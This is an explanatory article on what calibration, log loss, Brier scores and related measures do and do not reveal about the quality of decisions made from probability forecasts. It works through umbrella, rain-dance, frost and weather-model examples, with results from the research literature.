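# What calibration and log loss can and cannot show about systems that act on their predictions

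## What do calibration and log loss measure, and what does acting add?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 given to an event whose outcome the forecaster does not yet know, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Unless the number is 0 or 1, no single outcome can prove it right or wrong. Evaluators therefore collect many forecasts, compare each with what happened, and average the results. Calibration and log loss are two common ways of doing this, and both require only the forecasts and their outcomes.

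A system that acts on its forecasts should also be judged by the effects of its actions, which the lists of forecasts and outcomes may not record. This gap now matters in practice. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the lead had been 20.03 points. AI agents now also act on their own predictions. For example, the company FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi wherever its system's forecast disagrees with the market.

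### The scores

A forecaster is calibrated if, for each probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases to which it assigns p. For example, it should rain on about 70 of every 100 days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, states the idea more generally: over a chosen set of cases, the forecast probabilities should add up to the number of events that occur. Calibration is therefore always relative to a set of cases, and a forecaster can be calibrated over the whole year but badly miscalibrated in July.

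Systems seldom make exactly the same forecast twice, so evaluators usually sort forecasts into bins and average the gap between forecast and observed frequency across the bins to get a calibration error. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, points out that this value depends on the number and width of the bins, and that both choices are arbitrary.

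Other scores grade each forecast separately before averaging. The Brier score of a forecast p is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not. Lower is better for both. Some papers flip the sign of the logarithmic score so that higher is better, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) does, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the convention has shifted over the years. Gneiting credits the logarithmic score to a 1952 paper by Good. Developers also minimise log loss when they train a language model to predict the next word.

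If a forecast gives rain an 80% chance and it rains, the Brier score is 0.04 and the log loss, with natural logarithms, is 0.22. If the day stays dry, they are 0.64 and 1.61. For a 99% forecast and a dry day, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, and the log loss, which has no maximum, is 4.61. If even one event happens after a forecast of exactly 0, the average log loss is infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

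Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, which explains much of their standing. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution it believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For example, if a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 80%, reporting 80% gives an expected log loss of 0.50, while reporting 60% gives 0.59 and reporting 95% gives 0.64. Reporting 80% also gives the best expected Brier score.

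Many natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty is the distance between p and y, a forecaster who believes 80% has an expected penalty of 0.8 − 0.6p, which is lowest at p = 1, so they do best to claim certainty. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the forecast falls on the right side of 50%, has a different weakness, which is that forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check for yes-or-no questions but advise against it as a main measure.

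### Two calibrated forecasters

Calibration error is not strictly proper either, and a simple example shows why that matters. Suppose it rains on 20 of 100 days. The base-rate forecaster announces the long-run frequency of rain, 20%, every morning. The sorting forecaster studies the sky and announces 80% on 20 of the days, 16 of which turn out wet, and 5% on the other 80, 4 of which turn out wet.

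Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. It rained on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, 80% of the days with an 80% forecast and 5% of the days with a 5% forecast. But the base-rate forecaster gives the same forecast every day, so it doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy. Simeone makes the general point that a predictor that ignores its observations and always returns the overall frequency is calibrated, and so is one that uses all the information correctly.

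Log loss and the Brier score do separate the two. The base-rate forecaster averages a log loss of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.16; the sorting forecaster averages 0.26 and 0.07. The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so zero is perfect. Resolution measures how far the event's frequency varies from one forecast value to another, and higher is better. Uncertainty comes from the events themselves, and no forecaster controls it. The base-rate forecaster gets 0 − 0 + 0.16 and the sorting forecaster gets 0 − 0.09 + 0.16, so they differ only in resolution.

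*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes the same extreme in an experiment where people judged whether cells were blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. Half of the cells were blast cells, so a participant who always answered 50% would be perfectly calibrated but have a resolution of zero. A participant who answered 100% for every blast cell and 0% for every other cell would also be perfectly calibrated, and would have the highest possible resolution.

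Calibration can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of the hundred is elected, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the front-runners is elected, so 20% of the 10% forecasts come true and none of the 0.5% forecasts do, which makes this forecaster's calibration look worse. But the informed forecaster has the better log loss, at roughly 0.032 per question against 0.056.

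The problem in this example is partly the tiny sample. Five forecasts of 10% imply an average of 0.5 popes, so no conclave could have produced a matching frequency in that bin. Over many conclaves, the informed forecaster might turn out to be calibrated as well. A larger sample would not change the rain example, because the base-rate forecaster would stay calibrated as long as the climate held steady and would never become more informative.

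Log loss and the Brier score depend on how predictable the questions are. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin flips and about 0.05 for events that happen one time in twenty. A low score may therefore come from easy questions. Comparisons are meaningful when forecasters answer the same questions, as the two rain forecasters do.

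### From forecasts to policies

We can see what the forecasts are worth only when someone uses them. Höltgen gives payoffs for a person deciding each morning whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day counts as 1 unit of nuisance, getting caught in the rain without it counts as 3, and the other two outcomes count as 0. If the probability of rain is p, the expected nuisance is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so taking it is better whenever p exceeds 25%.

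A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "Take the umbrella if the forecast is above 25%." The policy value is the average result when someone follows the rule, in whatever units matter to them. Five policies have the following values over the same 100 days, with bad results counted as negative numbers.

| Policy | Days with umbrella | Policy value per day |
|---|---|---|
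| Always take it | 100 | −0.80 |
| Never take it | 0 | −0.60 |
| 25% rule, base-rate forecasts | 0 | −0.60 |
| 25% rule, sorting forecasts | 20 | −0.16 |
| Perfect foresight | 20 | 0 |

The base-rate forecasts never cross 25%, so someone who acts on them never takes an umbrella. Acting on the sorting forecasts cuts the average cost by almost three quarters.

Regret is the policy value lost compared with the best available alternative, so a claim of low regret means little unless the alternatives are specified. Compared with perfect foresight, the person using the sorting forecasts has a regret of 0.16 a day. Compared with every other rule that sees only those forecasts, the regret is zero, because no rule makes better use of them. The person with the base-rate forecasts also makes the best possible use of them, though they are poor forecasts, and has a regret of 0.44 only when the sorting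 forecasts are also available.

Log loss depends only on the forecasts and the weather, but policy value also depends on what the user stands to gain or lose. Suppose another person hates carrying an umbrella needlessly, which they count as a loss of 9, and hardly minds getting wet, which they count as a loss of 1. Their threshold for taking the umbrella rises to a 90% chance of rain. Neither forecaster gives a probability that high, so this person never takes the umbrella, and the sorting forecaster's much lower log loss is worth nothing to them.

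### Umbrellas, rain dances and forecasts that people read

Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, but some actions can change the outcome being predicted. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) contrasted the umbrella decision with that of a policymaker who faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. A study of rain could help with both decisions, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only the chance of rain, while deciding whether to pay for the dance requires knowing whether dancing causes rain.

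Their formula makes the division exact. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct effect of the action on the payoff. Its size depends on Y (an umbrella is worth more in the rain), so estimating it requires predicting Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the action on the outcome, which requires causal inference to estimate. This second term is zero for the umbrella. The rain dance in the example could help only by bringing rain, so its first term is zero.

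In some situations, the action changes only the payoff. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that such problems are common and neglected, using hip and knee replacement as their main example. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it makes sense only for patients who live long enough to benefit. The researchers used claims from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for the elderly, to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They fitted their model on 65,395 patients who had the surgery in 2010 and tested it on another 32,695. In their simulation, reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible patients of ordinary risk would avert 10,512 futile procedures a year and redirect $158 million.

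They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them. If they had included those deaths, the surgery would have affected the outcome being predicted, and prediction alone would not have been enough. The same operation can therefore pose an umbrella problem or a rain-dance problem, depending on which deaths one counts. They still had to assume that later deaths were independent of the surgery, but that is more plausible than assuming the same about deaths in the first month.

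When the action changes the outcome, the decision maker needs two probabilities: the chance of rain if the village dances and the chance if it does not. Both must be probabilities under an intervention, meaning that someone sets the action from outside the process that used to choose it. Neither rain forecaster above provides them. The sorting forecaster could keep up a log loss of 0.26 through a whole season of dances, and still nobody would know whether dancing works. Most real actions involve both terms of the formula. A drug, for example, has side effects that the patient bears regardless of the outcome, and it also alters the course of the disease.

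A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. If a respected analyst publishes a 60% chance that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If a navigation app predicts a jam on the ring road, enough drivers may take another route to keep the road clear. A simple test is whether keeping the forecast secret could change the outcome. Secrecy might save the bank, but it would not affect whether it rains. Scores are harder to interpret when predictions are performative, because the forecast partly produces the outcome used to grade it. The analyst's log loss improves if the withdrawals cause the bank to fail, and the app's gets worse if its warning prevents the jam.

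The standard theory of acting on forecasts mostly covers decisions like carrying an umbrella, which don't affect the event being forecast. Simeone, for instance, assumes that the agent cannot modify its environment, and calibration's guarantees about decisions depend on that assumption. A small bet on Kalshi usually satisfies it, because the stake changes the bettor's wealth but not the event. A very large bet may not, because it moves a market price that other people read as a forecast.

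## When are good predictive scores enough for good decisions?

A weather forecaster can serve people with different concerns. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, mention deciding whether to carry an umbrella, hold a party outdoors or turn off the sprinklers. The forecaster can announce a probability of rain without knowing how bad a wet party would be, because each user combines that probability with how good or bad each outcome would be for them.

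The best argument for predictive scores is that an evaluator can compute them without knowing who will use the forecasts or for what. When users' decisions do not affect the predicted outcome, several theorems also link the scores to the losses that result from those decisions.

### Why users can trust calibrated forecasts

Suppose a user who takes action a pays a cost L(a, y), where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Given a forecast p, the user works out the expected cost of each action,

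p L(a, 1) + (1 − p) L(a, 0),

and takes the action for which it is lowest. This is called best-responding to the forecast.

A rule that uses only the forecast takes the same action on every day with forecast p. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on a fraction p of those days, so the average cost of any action on them equals the expected cost that the user calculated. The action with the lowest expected cost therefore also has the lowest average cost. (Choosing at random between actions gives a weighted average of their costs, so it can't do better.) This holds for every value of p, so over all days the user's average cost matches what they expected, and no other rule based only on the forecast would have had a lower average cost. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call these two guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets".

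The sorting forecaster from the rain example illustrates both. The user loses 1 by carrying an umbrella needlessly and 3 by getting soaked. On the 80 days with a 5% forecast, the user leaves the umbrella at home, with an expected loss of 0.15 a day. On the 20 days with an 80% forecast, the user takes it, with an expected loss of 0.20 a day. The expected loss averages 0.16 a day over all 100 days, which matches the actual average. Now suppose it rains on 40% of the days to which a forecaster gives 20%. On those days the user leaves the umbrella at home expecting to lose 0.60 a day, but loses 1.20 on average. Carrying it would have reduced the average loss to 0.60.

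Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that if best-responding is the best forecast-based rule in every decision problem, the forecasts must be calibrated. One problem is enough to show this. The user chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is its squared distance from the outcome. The best response is to repeat the forecast. If the user instead chose the outcome's actual frequency among cases with the same forecast, the average loss would fall by the average squared gap between forecast and frequency. That reduction is zero only if the forecasts are calibrated.

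None of this makes the costs low. Someone who relies on the base-rate forecaster expects to pay 0.60 a day and duly pays it.

### A proper score adds up the losses of many users

The umbrella user takes an umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Dividing both costs by 4 doesn't change the choice, and makes a false alarm cost 0.25 and a miss 0.75. Any yes-or-no decision of this kind can be rescaled so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The user should then act when the probability exceeds c. The person who hates carrying umbrellas has c = 0.9.

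The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper score is a weighted sum of the losses in these threshold decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and credits Schervish with recognising it as a sum over decisions.

For a smooth score the derivation is short. Let S(p, 1) be the penalty for forecast p when it rains and S(p, 0) the penalty when it does not. If the true chance of rain is q, the expected penalty is q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0). A proper score makes this lowest at p = q, so its slope there is zero:

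q S′(q, 1) + (1 − q) S′(q, 0) = 0.

It follows that S′(q, 0)/q equals −S′(q, 1)/(1 − q). Call this common value w(q). If a perfect forecast has a penalty of zero, adding up the slopes from the perfect forecast to p gives

S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc and S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc.

The first integral adds up the losses on a dry day, when every user with a threshold c below p takes an unneeded umbrella and loses c. The second adds up the losses on a wet day, when every user with a threshold above p gets wet and loses 1 − c. The function w(c) is the weight on users with threshold c. It can't be negative, because the expected penalty has slope w(p)(p − q), and a negative weight would let a forecaster lower that penalty by moving p away from the true probability q.

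For the Brier score, S(p, 0) = p², whose slope is 2p, so the weight is 2 at every threshold. (The main theorem in Flores and colleagues omits this factor of 2, which appears in their appendix and doesn't affect rankings.) For log loss, S(p, 0) = −log(1 − p), whose slope is 1/(1 − p), so the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)). Log loss therefore puts far more weight on decisions where one error is much worse than the other. Thresholds between 1% and 10% get slightly more total weight than those between 10% and 50%.

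The two rain forecasters give users the following average losses per day.

| Threshold c | Loss, base-rate forecasts | Loss, sorting forecasts | Brier weight | Log loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.016 | 0.016 | 2 | 51.0 |
| 10% | 0.080 | 0.040 | 2 | 11.1 |
| 25% | 0.150 | 0.040 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.040 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 2 | 11.1 |

Users with thresholds below 5% or above 80% do equally well with either forecaster, and users with thresholds in between do better with the sorting forecaster. Adding up the losses over all thresholds with a weight of 2 gives the Brier scores, which are 0.07 for the sorting forecaster and 0.16 for the other. In this example no user does worse with the better-scoring forecaster, but in other cases a forecaster can have a better total score and still be worse for a particular user.

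### The case against accuracy and AUC

Flores and colleagues use this representation to argue that evaluators should report the Brier score or log loss more often. They point out that accuracy equals 1 minus twice the loss at c = 0.5. The sorting forecaster has a loss of 0.04 there, so its accuracy is 92%. Accuracy therefore reflects the interests only of a user who finds false alarms and misses equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release.

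AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every forecast would ruin the calibration but leave AUC unchanged. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for calibrated forecasts, AUC is also an average over threshold decisions, with the thresholds taken from the model's own forecasts. The sorting forecaster gives only forecasts of 5% and 80%, so its AUC of 0.875 reflects the losses of users with thresholds of exactly 5% and 80%, regardless of how much those users' decisions matter.

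AUC is useful when a fixed budget links the decisions. If a hospital has a limited and varying number of intensive care beds, for example, the ranking of patients is what matters. Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score and log loss for independent decisions with uncertain thresholds, which they believe is the usual situation.

To see which measures are reported in practice, the researchers used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported AUC. Proper scores appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. A second review with a stronger model gave consistent results, and the researchers checked a handful of papers by hand. Those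 checks support the counts better than they support the claim that most of the papers used the wrong measure, which depends on what kind of decision each classifier was for. The second model classified nearly all the decisions as independent, but the researchers left that result out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected in 2017 that the Brier score averages over thresholds nobody would use in medicine. A doctor deciding on a biopsy, for example, might consider thresholds between 5% and 20% but never 90%. The threshold representation suggests adding up losses only between two plausible thresholds, a and b. Flores and colleagues show a simple way to do this. The evaluator raises every forecast below a to a, lowers every forecast above b to b, computes the Brier score, and subtracts the score a perfect forecaster would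 get after the same adjustment. The result is proper but not strictly proper. If a is 5% and b is 20%, forecasts of 1% and 4% get the same score because they lead to the same choices for every user whose threshold is in that range.

### When forecasts are only nearly calibrated

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much they could lose by trusting them. Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, measures the most they could lose. In a given decision problem, the loss is the difference between the payoff from the best possible rule for turning forecasts into actions and the payoff from taking the forecasts at face value. Calibration decision loss is the largest such difference over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1.

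Gopalan and Hu bound the calibration decision loss between E² and 2E, where E is the ordinary calibration error, meaning the average gap between forecast and frequency without any binning. With an error of 0.05, the worst-affected user could therefore lose between 0.0025 and 0.10 per decision.

Forecasts that are off by 5 points can lead to very different losses. Suppose a forecaster always announces 50% for an event that happens 55% of the time. A user whose threshold is just above 50% always bets against the event and wins 45% of the bets instead of 55%, a loss of 0.10. Now suppose the forecasts are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is 5 points too high. An error changes a user's action only if their threshold lies between the forecast and the true frequency. Few forecasts fall that close to any one threshold, and for those that do, the two actions are almost equally good. The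 loss at the worst threshold is therefore roughly 0.0025.

Nobody can reliably estimate calibration decision loss from a finite sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why with the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose true loss is zero. Its forecasts are spread between 1/3 and 2/3, and each appears only once in any sample. With hindsight, one could devise a rule that replaces each forecast with the outcome that followed it. This rule would seem to beat the forecasts by at least 1/9, however large the sample.

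There are two ways to avoid this problem. Gopalan and colleagues restrict the alternative rules so that a higher forecast is never read as a lower probability, and a finite sample is then enough. Bairaktari and colleagues instead ask users to round the forecasts before acting on them, so that many cases share the same value. They propose a measure that can be estimated from a modest sample at close to the best possible rate. Rounding seems the easier condition to meet because the user controls it, whereas restricting the alternatives means assuming something about how the forecaster goes wrong.

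### Forecasting for an unknown user

Calibration is sufficient for good decisions but can be more than users need. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, consider a forecaster that does not know its users' payoffs. (The first author is Robert Kleinberg, not the Kleinberg of the rain-dance paper.) If a user always takes the best action given the forecast, the user's losses are themselves a proper score. To protect every user, a forecaster must therefore do well on every bounded proper score at once.

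The U-calibration error is the largest regret on any of these scores, compared with announcing the overall frequency every day. For users with payoffs between −1 and 1, it is at most four times the total calibration error, so a low calibration error guarantees low regret for all of them. To estimate the U-calibration error within a factor of two, an evaluator needs to check only the scores that correspond to a single yes-or-no threshold.

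A forecaster can have a low U-calibration error and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose it rains on half the days and a forecaster announces 50% every day. If each forecast is then moved by a different tiny amount, up on wet days and down on dry ones, every forecast is unique and the observed frequency of rain for each is 0 or 1. The calibration error rises from zero to about one half, even though every forecast has moved towards the truth and no user is worse off.

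This tolerance makes U-calibration easier to achieve than calibration. Even if the weather over T days is chosen to make the error as large as possible, a forecaster can keep total U-calibration error to around √T, whereas total calibration error must grow at least as fast as about T^0.54. But U-calibration only guarantees that users will do about as well as if they had relied on the long-run frequency, and they may still be able to do much better by reinterpreting the forecasts.

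### Decision calibration

Full calibration becomes impractical when there are many possible outcomes. A model that assigns probabilities to seven skin conditions produces a list of seven numbers, and it hardly ever produces the same list twice. The data needed to check how often each condition occurs for each list grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking only what affects decisions. Forecasts are decision calibrated for a set of users if the loss each user computes from the forecasts equals, on average, the loss they incur. This must hold both when users follow their own best-response rule and when they follow any other user's. No user could therefore do better by following another user's rule. If each user has at most K actions, the amount of data required grows only polynomially with K and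 the number of outcomes.

They also devised an algorithm to repair an existing model. It searches for a division of the forecasts into K regions, one per action, in which average forecasts and average outcomes differ most. It then shifts the forecasts in each region by the difference and repeats until the gaps are small. These changes don't increase the squared error, apart from a small sampling error.

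They tested it on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images with seven diagnoses. In one example, a hospital chose whether to treat. Before the repair, its true losses were generally much greater than the forecasts implied, and afterwards the two almost matched. The researchers also tried 500 randomly generated sets of payoffs with three actions each. The gap between expected and actual losses shrank, but actual losses fell only slightly. The main benefit was that the hospital knew how large its losses would be, which is valuable when it can't follow up every patient.

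Even when forecasts are decision-calibrated, a different rule for acting on them can do better. Suppose our umbrella user gets equal numbers of 10% and 20% forecasts, and that it rains on 30% of the "10%" days and none of the "20%" days. The user never takes the umbrella and expects an average loss of 0.45 a day. The actual average loss is the same, because the average forecast and the average frequency of rain are both 15%. Someone who knew the true frequencies would take the umbrella only on "10%" days, which would reduce the average loss to 0.35 a day.

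But the user doesn't know them. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the user knows only that the forecasts are decision calibrated, the minimax rule (the one with the best worst case) is to take the forecasts at face value.

When forecasts are decision calibrated, no other rule can guarantee the user a higher average payoff than best-responding does. Let V be the average payoff that the user expects from best-responding. Decision calibration ensures that the average outcome matches the average forecast within the group of cases where the user takes each action. Best-responding therefore earns V whatever the true frequencies are. Decision calibration is also consistent with every forecast being exactly right, in which case no rule can earn more than V.

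The result also holds for several users at once if the forecasts are decision calibrated for each of them. If the forecasts fall short of decision calibration, a cautious user should hedge. Kiyani and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict bicycle rentals and used its forecasts to choose staffing levels. Under ordinary conditions, taking the forecasts at face value gave an average payoff of 0.474, and hedging gave 0.463. When the researchers chose outcomes to lower the payoff from taking the forecasts at face value as much as the network's weaker calibration allowed, that payoff fell to 0.393, while hedging gave 0.412.

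### Three conditions

The no-regret proof depends on three conditions.

- The user's actions do not affect the outcome.
- The user knows the payoffs.
- The user has no relevant information beyond the forecast.

The first condition lets us replace one action with another in the proof while the frequency of rain stays at p. It holds for carrying an umbrella but would fail for an action that changed the chance of rain.

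Even if the forecaster doesn't know the payoffs, the user must, because choosing the best action for a forecast requires a cost for every combination of action and outcome. These costs can be hard to settle. Flores and colleagues note that men considering treatment for prostate cancer may agree that survival comes first and still disagree about how bad the side effects are. The payoffs must also be ones whose average the user wants to maximise, so someone who would be ruined by a loss has to count it as worse than its value in money. As Zhao and colleagues caution, the guarantees concern averages over a population, so they don't show that any individual decision was sound.

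The third condition is needed because the proof applies only to rules that take the same action in every case with the same forecast, and a user with other information could treat those cases differently. Even knowing the date counts as other information if the forecaster is calibrated over the year but not in July. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many groups as well as overall, can address this problem, but only for groups that the forecaster's designers can identify in their data.

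Jessica Hullman (2024), on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, argues that this condition clashes with how organisations use predictive models. Organisations often keep a human expert in charge because they expect the expert to notice things the model can't. If the expert had nothing to add, the organisation could automate the decision. Hullman cites Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, who show that a decision maker with additional information can't always find the best policy using forecasts calibrated on the model's own information.

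Suppose a calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of infection, and 20 of them are infected. A doctor who relies on the forecast alone and treats only patients with a risk above 50% would treat nobody and miss all 20 infections. But at the bedside, the doctor sees that 20 of the patients are confused. Of these, 16 are infected, compared with 4 of the other 80. If the doctor treated just the confused patients, she would miss only 4 infections and treat 4 patients unnecessarily.

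The doctor can't choose that policy without knowing how often confused patients with a 20% forecast are infected, and calibration doesn't measure that. Another hospital's model might already use nurses' notes about confusion, so that a confused patient with a 20% forecast does have a 20% risk. Both models are calibrated, and both doctors see the same forecast and symptom, but only the first doctor should treat the patient.

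## How can the forecast with the better score lead to worse decisions?

Suppose a grower can cover an orchard for 1 unit a night to protect it from frost. Frost does 10 units of damage to an uncovered orchard and none to a covered one, so covering it reduces the expected loss when the chance of frost is above 10%. The true chance is 5% on half the nights and 50% on the other half. Covering the orchard doesn't affect the weather, so the grower needs only the probability of frost to decide.

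Forecaster A announces 12% on the safer nights and 50% on the riskier ones. Forecaster B announces 5% and 70%. Each gets one of the two probabilities right. Their errors can be compared by excess log loss, which is the expected log loss of a forecast minus that of the true probability. For a forecast q and a true probability p, it equals

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P, Q), measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A's error is 0.029 nats on the safer nights, and B's is 0.087 nats on the riskier ones. Each error affects half the nights.

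| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess log loss (nats) | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| Excess Brier score | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| Calibration error | 0.035 | 0.100 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Cost per night | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A has the better log loss, Brier score and calibration, but relying on it costs the grower a third more. Both of A's forecasts are above the grower's 10% threshold, so a grower who uses A protects the orchard every night and pays 1. With B, the grower leaves the trees uncovered on the safer nights, for an average loss of 0.50, and pays 1 on the riskier nights. Knowing the true probabilities would not reduce these losses. A's error is smaller than B's, but it puts the forecast for the safer nights above the threshold and so changes the decision. B's error has no such effect, because 50% and 70% both call for protection.

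A is the better choice for a grower whose protection costs 6, which makes the threshold 60%. A's forecasts never reach 60%, so this grower never pays for protection and loses an average of 2.75 a night, the lowest possible. B's 70% forecasts lead the grower to pay for protection on nights when it isn't worth the price, which raises the average to 3.25. A leads to wrong decisions for growers with thresholds between 5% and 12%, and B does so for those with thresholds between 50% and 70%. Log loss adds up the harm over all thresholds, as the threshold representation shows, and B's total is larger.

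### Calibration does not remove the problem

A grower with a long record of A's forecasts could notice that frost follows a 12% forecast only 5% of the time. Treating 12% as 5% would then cut the cost to 0.75. But the forecaster with the better score can also lead to worse decisions when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

Suppose frost comes on 25 of 100 nights. Forecaster C gives a 0% chance of frost on 50 nights, none of which freeze, and a 50% chance on the other 50, half of which do. Forecaster D gives an 80% chance on 25 nights, 20 of which freeze, and a 1 in 15 chance on the other 75, 5 of which freeze. D has the better log loss (0.31 against 0.35) and the better Brier score (0.087 against 0.125). Yet the grower with the 10% threshold should prefer C. With C, the grower protects the orchard on 50 nights, at a cost of 1 each, and suffers no damage, for a total cost of 50. With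 D, the grower protects it on 25 nights and suffers 5 unprotected frosts, at a cost of 10 each, for a total cost of 75. C is better at identifying safe nights, which is what matters when frost costs much more than protection.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends the Murphy curve, which plots a forecaster's average loss at every decision threshold. Comparing two forecasters' curves can show which users each one suits. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, no user who takes the forecasts at face value does worse with that forecaster, and no proper score ranks it lower. If the curves cross, which forecaster is better depends on the user.

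Their examples include day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. Forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat those from the Korean Space Weather Agency at every threshold. The Korean forecasts had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193). But their log loss was infinite, because at least one of them gave zero probability to an outcome that occurred, while Dublin's was 0.587. So even two strictly proper scores can rank forecasters differently.

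Such reversals happen only among imperfect forecasters. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) points out that the best possible forecast ranks first under any evaluation, but the order of the others can depend on the evaluation used. C and D are both calibrated, but each lacks some information that the other has.

### Two weather models, three kinds of decision

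In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) looked for such reversals in real weather forecasts. They compared two systems that each express uncertainty by generating 50 possible versions of the coming weather. IFS ENS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, runs a physical simulation repeatedly with slightly different starting conditions and parameters. ArchesWeatherGen is a machine-learning model trained on historical weather data to generate the next day's weather, and it forecasts further ahead by feeding its output back in. They used forecasts for Europe in 2021, up to 15 days ahead.

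The standard score for a quantity such as temperature is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It adds up the Brier score for the event "the temperature is at most z" over every value of z. The two systems had similar scores, although ArchesWeatherGen did slightly worse on night-time temperatures 7 and 10 days ahead.

Raeth and Ludwig then simulated users who choose the action with the lowest average cost over the 50 versions. They set three tasks:

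- **Frost.** A grower decides whether to protect plants that die at or below a temperature θ and are safe from θ + 3°C, with costs changing steadily in between. Failing to protect plants that die costs 10r, and protecting plants that were safe costs 10(1 − r). The researchers varied θ from −4°C to 4°C and r between 0 and 1.
- **Heat.** A health agency decides whether to protect vulnerable people. The costs have the same form, with the greatest harm from heat at a temperature between 30°C and 38°C.
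- **Wind power.** An offshore operator promises one of ten levels of output or switches the turbines off. Higher promises earn more, but the operator pays a penalty for any shortfall. The researchers tried three penalty rates.

The clearest reversal was in the frost task, where relying on ArchesWeatherGen instead of IFS ENS at 15 days ahead cut costs by up to 15% for hardy plants but raised them by up to 11% for delicate ones. In the heat task, ArchesWeatherGen cut costs by up to 9% at 10 days ahead when the critical temperature was high. Differences were small for wind power. One day ahead, when most of the trading takes place, ArchesWeatherGen had a slightly worse CRPS but slightly lower costs. The researchers suspect that general scores are a better guide to this task because its decisions depend on the whole range of wind speeds.

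These percentages are the largest differences among many combinations of θ and r, and they come from a single year. Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions because they found no published ones for weather decisions. They also checked each system against a different record of the actual weather, which may account for some of the differences.

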